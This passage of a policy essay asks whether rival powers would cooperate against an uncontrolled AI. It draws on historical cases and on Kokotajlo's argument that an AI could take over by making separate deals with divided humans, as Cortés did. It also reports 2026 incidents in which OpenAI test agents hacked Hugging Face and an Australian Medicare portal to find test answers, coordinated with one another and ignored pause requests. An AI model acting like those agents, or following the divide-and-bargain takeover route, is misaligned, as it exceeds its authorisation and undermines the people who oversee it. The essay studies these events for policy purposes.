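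The biggest weakness of these surveys is that people give up nothing by saying they support a measure. In June 2026, 86 per cent of voters agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". The question did not mention that using the switch might close their employer or cut off a relative's medical care. People may also sincerely support a shutdown while hoping that others will make most of the sacrifices.

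## Historical cases of rivals facing a shared threat

Unlike pollsters, historians can study what people did when resisting a common danger required sacrifice. The questions for each case are whether people saw the threat as shared, whether whoever posed it could offer them separate deals, who defected and why, and whether cooperation outlasted the danger.

### Cortés and his allies in Mexico

In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He took its capital, Tenochtitlan, in August 1521. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) estimates that about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors made the final assault, so only about 1% of the attackers were Spanish.

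Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four city-states that had held out against the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards before joining them. Cortés wrote that their commander came to him with about fifty leading men to ask for his friendship, saying that they had already done their utmost against him by day and by night (reproduced in Fitch, 2004, *Cortes Meets Xicotencatl Tlaxcala Chief*). Cortés had good reason to make himself look formidable in this account.

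Tlaxcala's rulers disagreed about the alliance. According to the Benson Latin American Collection's online exhibition *Invasion of Mexico*, Xicoténcatl the Elder favoured it, while his son, who led the warriors, opposed it. The son reluctantly took 10,000 men to war in 1521, and Cortés had him hanged for desertion that year.

When the Tlaxcalans warned Cortés not to trust the Aztec emperor's men, he saw that the division between the two sides was useful to him. He told the Spanish king that he was "not a little pleased" to see them at odds, in a letter reproduced in *Cortes Thrilled to Learn of Divisions and Conflicts in Mexico* (Fitch, 2004). He privately thanked each side for its advice and let each believe that he trusted it more than the other.

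The Tlaxcalans, whom Mexicans later called traitors to their people, had no reason in 1519 to think of the Aztecs as their own people. When they joined the Spanish, they were siding with a small newcomer against the strongest power in the region, which is closer to balancing than to bandwagoning. They also expected a better outcome than they got. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo attributes this to a difference in how conquerors ruled. He explains that a victorious city in central Mexico usually taxed the places it defeated and left their politics and religion alone, whereas Spain wanted to rule directly.

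Tlaxcala did better than most. *Las historias tlaxcaltecas de la conquista y la construcción de una memoria* (Navarrete Linares, 2019) lists the privileges Tlaxcala won from the Crown: a coat of arms, a city council made up only of Tlaxcalan nobles, a ban on Spaniards settling in its territory, and Spanish noble status for its own nobility. It had to keep arguing for these privileges. In 1563 its envoys took the king a huge painted cloth celebrating Tlaxcala's joint victories with the Spaniards. A related Tlaxcalan history shows local people greeting Cortés with turkeys at a place where other sources record fighting.

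The nearby town of Huejotzingo had also sent warriors and supplies but fared much worse. Colonial administrators overtaxed its people in 1529–30. The king sided with them in 1538 and ordered the return of two-thirds of that tribute, according to World History Commons. But in 1560 officials raised the town's yearly payment from about 2,000 pesos to 14,800, plus maize. Forty years after the conquest, Spain's former allies could no longer resist the king and were competing for his favour. In the Council of Huejotzingo's *Letter to the King of Spain*, the town's leaders begged unsuccessfully for relief, recalling their loyal service and adding that the Tlaxcalans had often run away in battle.

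This is the commitment problem from the bargaining models. In 1521 Cortés could not have won without his allies, so his promises to them were believable. After the Aztecs were defeated, Spain needed each ally less. The Tlaxcalans may have kept more of their privileges partly because they remained useful to Spain, fighting for it from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States.

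### What Kokotajlo infers about AI

Kokotajlo argues that an AI system that starts out in one laboratory could take over without becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined, since Cortés conquered Mexico without that kind of advantage. He adds two conquests from the same period. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand men. All three used local allies, and all three won while also fighting their own side. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him.

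Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology and more experience of such encounters. Pizarro had talked to Cortés about his methods, while the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as largely diplomatic. An invader can start with a small force because each victory brings allies for the next battle, including former enemies. An AI takeover might therefore begin as a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, and end with the AIs in charge.

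One reader thought disease was a better explanation, since Europeans brought infections to which people in the Americas had no immunity. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached central Mexico only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that disease did not help Albuquerque. He added a caveat that such conquests might need a period of chaos, but withdrew it after reading more history. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without the epidemic, and possibly more than 50 per cent.

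This reply works better for Mexico than for Peru, where an epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and helped start a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Historians disagree about how severe the Mexican epidemic was. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest* (McCaa, 1994) responds to the historian Francis J. Brooks's claim that the 1520 outbreak was mild.

Another objection is that the allies had aims of their own. A commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors* argued that Cortés and Pizarro had brought down new and unpopular empires with local help, and that Spain controlled far less territory afterwards than the word "conquest" implies. On this view, the Tlaxcalans used Cortés as much as he used them. Kokotajlo accepted most of these facts but thought the important date was when the locals lost any realistic chance of driving the invaders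 out. If that happened within a few years, he thought it mattered little that the worst consequences came much later. People who had bargained with an AI system might likewise pass that point while they still seemed to be winning.

Kokotajlo also faced the objection that he had picked out successful conquests. He replied that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so the Spanish had no others there to fail against. When someone asked him about failures, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved, and said he did not know the full record elsewhere. He found Albuquerque by predicting that there would be a third case and then looking for one. This was a limited test, because a search for conquerors will mostly find successful ones. The objection does not refute his claim that a small force can *occasionally* take over a large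 region, but estimating how often this happens would require counting the failures.

The commenter noted that the Portuguese achieved little in China or Japan, and that the Maya, who were already divided among many small states, held out far better than the Aztecs. The Maya complicate the case for unity because they had no single ruler to capture, whereas Pizarro could give orders to much of the Inca empire through its captured emperor. If the world put its whole defence against AI under one authority, it might coordinate better but also be easier to take over.

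### Occupied France

Tlaxcala's leaders could believe they were siding with the lesser danger, but France's leaders in June 1940 had just lost to Germany, the greater one. In March, France and Britain had promised each other not to make a separate peace. After six weeks of fighting, a new French government under Marshal Philippe Pétain signed an armistice anyway. Germany occupied the north and the Atlantic coast and let Pétain's government, based in Vichy, run the rest. It also kept more than a million French prisoners of war, whom it could use in bargaining. In 1942 it agreed to release one prisoner for every three skilled workers who went to Germany.

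In *Vichy France* (1972), the historian Robert Paxton used German archives to argue that Vichy wanted closer cooperation than Hitler did. Its leaders expected Britain to lose soon and hoped for a good place in a German-run Europe, but they gained very little. German troops took over the south in November 1942, and forced-labour drafts eventually sent more than 600,000 French workers to Germany.

Paxton estimated that about 400,000 people, or 2 per cent of French adults, took an active part in the resistance. Adding everyone willing to read an underground newspaper brought the figure to about 10 per cent. Such counts miss many people, because someone who hid a neighbour usually left no record of it. About three-quarters of the Jews in France survived, many with help from people who took the risk of hiding them. But the French state also helped the Germans. In July 1942, some 4,500 French police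 arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris in two days.

Most people in occupied France neither resisted nor collaborated at first. More joined the resistance from 1943, when Germany was losing and young men had to choose between hiding and forced labour. The rival resistance movements did not form a joint council until May 1943, when they brought together members ranging from Communists to conservatives. By 1947, the Communists were out of government again. If people respond to an AI system in the same way, a small minority would fight early, and many more would wait until resistance looked likely to succeed or obedience became more dangerous than refusal.

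### The alliance against Germany

In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany, and the two countries divided Poland. For nearly two years the Soviet Union sold Germany grain and oil while Britain fought Germany. In 1941 Churchill correctly warned Stalin that a German attack was coming, but Stalin ignored the warning because he suspected a British trick to draw him into the war.

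Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 led Britain and the Soviet Union to ally against him. Within three weeks they had promised each other not to make a separate peace. The United States eventually sent the Soviet Union supplies worth about $11 billion. Senator Harry Truman had suggested helping Germany or the Soviet Union, whichever was losing, so that they would kill as many of each other's people as possible, although he did not want Hitler to win.

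Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted one another throughout their alliance against Germany. Stalin asked for a landing in northern France in 1942 and had to wait until June 1944, while the Soviet army did most of the fighting on land. In January 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender, partly to reassure Stalin that they would not settle with Germany behind his back. In early 1945 American intelligence officers met an SS general in Switzerland to discuss the surrender of German forces in Italy, and Stalin still accused his allies of seeking a separate settlement. Britain and the United States also hid their atomic bomb project from him, and he learned about it from spies.

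The alliance held until Germany surrendered, but by 1948 the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin. The alliance lasted as long as it did partly because each ally could see the others fighting and because Hitler had become a very poor partner for a separate deal. Governments facing an AI system could copy the 1943 pledge by promising in advance to refuse any private deal with it and to report every offer it made. But this promise might be harder to check than the position of an army.

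### Smallpox

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against smallpox during the Cold War. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate the disease. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, D. A. Henderson, led an intensified campaign from 1967, when smallpox was still infecting at least 10 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

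Smallpox eradication is the most successful case here, and also the easiest. WHO's official history, *Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner et al., 1988), puts the cost of the intensified campaign at about $300 million, which is tiny for a programme that lasted more than a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union had already eliminated the disease at home and wanted to keep it out. Vaccinating one district protected the people in it even if the next district did nothing, so governments could act before they trusted their rivals. The campaign also didn't require any country to close an industry or let inspectors into its military laboratories.

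The Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox, but according to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, it was also secretly producing the virus as a weapon. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating. A government could likewise help remove an AI system from the world's networks while keeping a copy.

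### COVID-19

COVID-19 also spread across borders, but governments had to respond within weeks and at enormous cost. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases in December 2019, and the police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response at the request of WHO's member states, reported in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) that WHO could have declared an international emergency at least a week before it did on 30 January. The panel also concluded that most countries then wasted February by waiting to see what would happen.

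Many governments put their own populations first once the COVID-19 pandemic frightened them. By late April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other goods, according to the World Trade Organization. Germany and France limited exports of protective equipment in early March, when Italy, a close ally, badly needed it. India halted most vaccine exports during its own wave of infections in spring 2021, although an international scheme for poorer countries depended on an Indian manufacturer. By the end of 2021, about three in four people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest.

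Scientists cooperated much better. A team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and researchers abroad began designing vaccines within days. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the day after publication. Much of the difference is probably because a country can share a genome and still have it, whereas giving away vaccine doses leaves it with fewer.

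Sharing technical information about a rogue AI system would also require little sacrifice, and many engineers would want to do it. But the information might expose a company's secrets or a weakness in a country's defences, so their governments might stop them, or intervene afterwards as officials in Shanghai did. A long shutdown would be more like sharing vaccines, since each country would have to give up something its citizens wanted.

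Some cooperation outlasted the COVID-19 emergency. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement, but they left the rules for sharing pathogens and vaccines, the issue that had divided countries most, to a later annex. The United States, one of the most powerful members, was leaving the organisation.

### How the public behaves, and what officials fear

Governments hid information early in the pandemic partly because they worried about the public's reaction. The officials in RAND's exercise about rogue AI agents also began by discussing how to prevent panic. Disaster researchers have argued since the 1950s that panic, meaning people fleeing without regard for anyone else, is rare.

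The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a well-documented example. The official inquiry by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that more than 99 per cent of the people below the impact floors of the World Trade Center got out. Survivors described orderly queues on the stairs and strangers helping people who could not walk. Ferries, tugs and private boats carried several hundred thousand people away from Lower Manhattan, mostly without anyone planning it.

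Lee Clarke and Caron Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, asked why people almost always accuse the general public of panicking rather than officials. They suggested that people in power can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 shows how fear of the public can do harm. After exaggerated reports of looting and violence, the mayor of New Orleans ordered police to switch from search and rescue to restoring order while people were still trapped in flooded houses. Days later, police officers shot six unarmed people on a bridge, killing two.

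The idea of elite panic has weaknesses. If panic means irrational and selfish flight, most officials do not panic either, since they usually act on bad information and believe they are protecting people. It would be unfair to judge officials by a looser definition than the public. Officials are also sometimes right to expect a large reaction. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. This advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left. Although they had good reasons to distrust what they were hearing, an evacuation of that size can block roads and leave hospitals without staff.

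Most of this evidence also comes from short, local disasters in which outside help was on its way. A worldwide shutdown could last for weeks and leave no unaffected region to send help. People might well go on helping their neighbours, but this could undermine containment. For example, someone who reconnected a clinic's computers to save a patient might let the AI system back in. Officials would be more likely to prevent this by explaining the danger than by hiding it.

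### Which cases an AI threat would resemble

| Case | Did people see the threat as shared? | Separate deals | Who defected or held back | Did cooperation last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mexico, 1519–21 | No. Many feared the Aztecs more | Yes, with each city | Tlaxcala, Huejotzingo and others joined Cortés | The allies kept serving Spain, on worsening terms |
| France, 1940–44 | By many, but few acted | Yes, using prisoners and a zone without German troops | Vichy collaborated, and most people waited | The resistance coalition split by 1947 |
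| Alliance against Germany, 1941–45 | After the invasion of June 1941 | Yes, until Hitler broke the main one | The Soviet Union, before 1941 | No |
| Smallpox, 1958–80 | Yes | None | The Soviet Union kept the virus for weapons | Yes, until eradication |
| COVID-19 | Yes, but late | None | Local officials hid cases, and many countries kept supplies | In part |

An uncontrolled AI system would share some features with each of these cases. Like a virus, it could copy itself and spread again from any country that had not removed it. The first weeks after a loss of control would probably be most like the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in early 2020, when the cause was unclear, the country where it began had reasons to stay quiet, and governments looked after themselves first.

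Smallpox could not plan, so the campaign against it is a poor guide to how rivals would respond to an AI system that could. The wartime alliance is a better guide if the system openly attacks several great powers at once.

If the AI system can bargain, the Spanish conquest of Mexico is the closest historical match. Cortés arrived with little power and unclear intentions, and the Tlaxcalans and others thought they could use him against older enemies. The comparison may understate the danger, because Spain needed the Tlaxcalans' labour and soldiers long after 1521 and so had a reason to keep some of its promises. An AI system with enough robots might have no such reason. The comparison may also overstate the danger, because a government that received an offer from an AI system could read about what happened to the Tlaxcalans, who had no earlier conquest to learn from.

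## How workers, companies and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to American companies broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody had told them to. The damage was small, but companies, employees and governments had to respond. Unlike players in a crisis exercise, they had money and reputations to lose.

### What the agents did

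The best-documented case began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI set them problems with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find them.

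A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Australia's defence minister said the portal held only aggregated figures and no patients' medical histories (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents got into outside systems.

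None of these incidents was a takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and Adrien Carreira, who helped investigate the attack there, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI could also turn its models off. It says in its technical report that by 23 July it had shut down work with the family of models mainly responsible, apart from one version that it found and shut down on 29 July. In Stix and colleagues' terms, these incidents look like deviations, since the known damage seems far below their threshold for a loss of control.

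Their definition also requires that people can stop a deviation easily, which is more doubtful here. On 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure, and it removed their access. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and a day later agents were back on the internet. Gruetzemacher warns against lifting containment too early, and OpenAI made that mistake even though it controlled the machines involved and didn't need anyone else's agreement.

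The agents' behaviour is also evidence about Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems would coordinate with one another. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they shared discoveries, divided up work and offered each other help. One agent paused because attacking Hugging Face might be unauthorised, until another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. But agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. Agents can therefore coordinate without anyone arranging it, but these all came from one company, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether systems built by rival companies would coordinate.

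### Who told whom, and when

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July | Did not notice |
| OpenAI identified its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was responsible and had reported the attack to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did not mention the possibility that an AI company had lost control of its own test.

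OpenAI did not suspect this at first either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, while investigating an alert from the day before, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Once the two companies compared their findings, they connected the cases in less than a day.

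This is encouraging, but it depended on both companies being willing to share what they had found. A defence ministry would be much less willing to tell a rival which of its passwords an intruder had stolen. The delay was also fairly harmless because Hugging Face could not respond with military force while it was unsure who had attacked it. RAND's exercise about rogue AI agents suggests that a similar delay between governments could be much more dangerous.

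Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack. It tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. Companies could easily arrange such access before an incident.

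Information had also failed to reach the right people inside OpenAI. In late May, a team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet. After a security alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not understand how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. All these people worked for the same employer, so rivalry between companies or countries cannot explain the failure.

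In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew its agent was responsible but was slow to warn anyone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails the Australian government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after recording it.

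The email went to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security team first saw it the following afternoon. The news did not reach the prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the officials who coordinate national cybersecurity until nine days after the email. Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

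OpenAI may have moved faster in July because Hugging Face had already announced that someone had attacked it, so OpenAI's role might well have come out anyway. In Australia, nobody had noticed the Medicare breach before OpenAI found it. OpenAI may also have been slower there because the breach was less serious and OpenAI found it while searching an enormous number of records. But if companies do warn victims faster when the victims already know that something is wrong, the victims who don't know, and who most need a warning, will tend to be warned last.

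A legal deadline for reporting incidents, which Somani and colleagues want governments to consider, might have shortened the month between 12 August and 10 September, but better attribution would not have. A named official to contact in each country would have helped in the nine days after 10 September.

### What AI workers asked for

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of companies building advanced AI published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's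 *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

Employees of fiercely competing companies signed the letter, but not many of them had to defy their employers to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the letter's aim in a statement that Zvi's AI newsletter reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how many employees would resist a company that wanted to keep a dangerous system running.

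This movement began before the attack on Hugging Face, though the attack probably strengthened it. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The following week, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported.

The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios compared their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses safety in similar terms. If the comparison is right, companies would need to face some penalty for racing. But the signatories' statement could equally well describe an assurance problem, in which each company would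 slow down if it were confident that the others would too.

Some people took greater personal risks than the letter required. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. He later pledged to donate his shares in the company, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported a bill to ban superintelligence, which their employers might otherwise build. One of them, the DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

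OpenAI fired three safety employees in October, according to Zvi in *AI #189*. Whatever the reasons, this could have made colleagues more cautious about speaking out. But none of these people is known to have refused to run a model or switched one off against a manager's orders, which is different from speaking out or resigning.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack on 25 July, along with models derived from it. It also delayed other training runs for its most advanced systems. The first step was fairly easy because the model was a prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. Delaying the other runs was a more serious sacrifice because it held up the company's next generation of products.

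According to Zvi's *AI #188*, OpenAI later withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before release because the model did not behave as intended. The company still released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it marketed as nearly as good as Astra and much cheaper, and by early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI was willing to hold back a flagship product for safety reasons, but not whether it would do so if that meant losing customers for a year.

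On 12 September Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he used the attack on Hugging Face as an example of how the dangers could grow. NDTV Profit's *Hit The Brakes* (2026) reported that Altman agreed and that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed too. The agreement was striking because Musk had been feuding publicly with both Amodei and Altman. But agreeing with a rival's essay commits a company to very little, and it helps with an assurance problem only if each company can then check what the others do.

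The companies made some progress on making their work easier to check. Altman said OpenAI would follow Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI was allowing at least some form of this by early December. It had also published a measurement of how its models improve over time and suggested that others could use it to track and pace progress. These steps are useful, but a rival would still have to trust that OpenAI had measured every model it was training.

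Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not join the other executives in calling for a general slowdown. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) that Zuckerberg wanted all companies, including Meta, to devote most of their computing power to serving customers instead of having AI improve itself. Wang added that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months over safety. A limit on self-improvement would do the least harm to whichever company was gaining least from it, so Meta's competitors might not regard Zuckerberg's proposal as neutral.

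Wang's post followed an essay of 22 November in which he argued that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* explains that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI system that improved itself without limits. His main evidence was a mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, with Anthropic's Claude. The essay shows that a senior executive feared a loss of control even at Meta, whose head had stood apart from the September appeal. Wang thought the industry's "default path" had to change, but he did not say whether Meta was on it.

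On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help develop later ones (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards that would allow progress "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". This is close to saying that OpenAI faces an assurance problem, but a company that intended to keep racing could say the same.

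The next day, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, presented Ergo, a large new open-weight model that companies could modify and run themselves. Amazon could not recall copies that others had downloaded, so a pause agreed later by the biggest AI companies would not cover them. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, which gave it more investors who could lose money from future delays.

Fear of lawsuits can limit cooperation too, even when companies are not competing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. But Hugging Face had already reported a crime, and The Record could not establish whether the company would withdraw its complaint. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers, and some of its technical investigators worked for those lawyers. OpenAI also asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident,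 but limited them to the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Those dates left out the warning signs in May and June, though OpenAI described some of them in its own report. A narrower review would have been quicker, but outsiders have less reason to trust a company's account of its own mistakes than the findings of independent investigators who could examine anything. A foreign government deciding whether to cut off its networks would probably want an independent investigation.

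### Washington's divided response

Many politicians agreed that the incidents were a warning. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the state legislators responsible for three of the strongest American AI safety laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot to us all". OpenAI had used the same expression a week earlier. This is more agreement than Gwern's remark about warning shots might suggest, but the president did not share it.

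On 14 September Donald Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them, implying that the executives had another motive. Sceptics of the executives' motives later gained some support when a draft bill Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked. According to Zvi's *AI #191*, the draft resembled an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but was weaker.

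Members of both parties had already proposed laws that would help if humans lost control of AI. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk". Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make companies maintain a way to shut down their systems. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman asking for information, as Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported.

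The election calendar and the rivalry with China hindered these proposals. The House of Representatives was about to leave Washington until after the midterm elections in November. Some Democrats asked it to stay, but the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that the country would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into regulation, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (2026). The Democrats' suggestions included waiving antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Without a waiver, companies might worry that agreeing to slow down together would break the law.

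On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. Zvi describes it as permission for the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, with encouragement to bring in outside evaluators. Some of the companies had spent years attacking one another, and the accord was more cooperation than they had managed on their own. But it was only "morally binding", so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. Companies that complied could still face an antitrust case, since a president's encouragement might not protect them.

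Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, made the strictest proposal. Their bills, introduced in late September, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was ready to supervise it. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and reckless violations of some rules could lead to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, who helped introduce the House bill, demanded in November that Democrats put a pause at the top of their agenda. On 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and repeated his demand.

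The table separates what people promised or proposed from what anyone had to do.

| Response | What it obliged anyone to do |
| --- | --- |
| Employees' letter, 28 July | Nothing |
| Executives' agreement to slow down, September | Nothing, though OpenAI later admitted some outside evaluators |
| Executive order by California's governor, September | State officials had to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies |
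| Superintelligence bills, 23–24 September | Nothing unless Congress passed them |
| White House accord, 29 September | Nothing that a court could enforce |
| Anthropic's delays, 30 November | Only Anthropic, which could change its mind |

Most of these responses came within five months of the attack, which is fast for legislation. Members of both parties in Congress were alarmed, but they could not overcome opposition from the president and the Speaker, and no binding federal measures were adopted. Congress might still act in a worse crisis. A smaller group could make emergency decisions more quickly, but in the United States that group would include the president.

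### Allies and the United Nations

Albanese expressed his "extreme concern" to Altman, even though Australia is a close ally of the United States and the American company's agent had entered an Australian government system by accident. His government set up a task force, and in October OpenAI admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The incident strengthened the case for an Australian AI safety law in 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers.

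If prosecutors took Chiodo's advice, companies would have a stronger reason to prevent such break-ins but might be less willing to report them. A law could reduce this problem by setting lighter penalties for companies that promptly warn their victims. Otherwise, OpenAI might reasonably conclude that it would have been better off saying nothing about a breach Australia had not noticed.

Cooperation between allies may also have weakened. In early October, Zvi reported that the White House was cutting off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The report was one line in a newsletter and did not explain how far the break went. If the report is right, one of the few government organisations able to check American companies' claims would be less useful in an emergency.

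On 23 September, Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global safety rules, as Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The executives could offer to slow their own companies, but they could not commit the United States to a treaty or inspections. Trump was less opposed to dealing directly with a rival, and later that week his government announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents.

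## Talks between the United States and China on AI incidents

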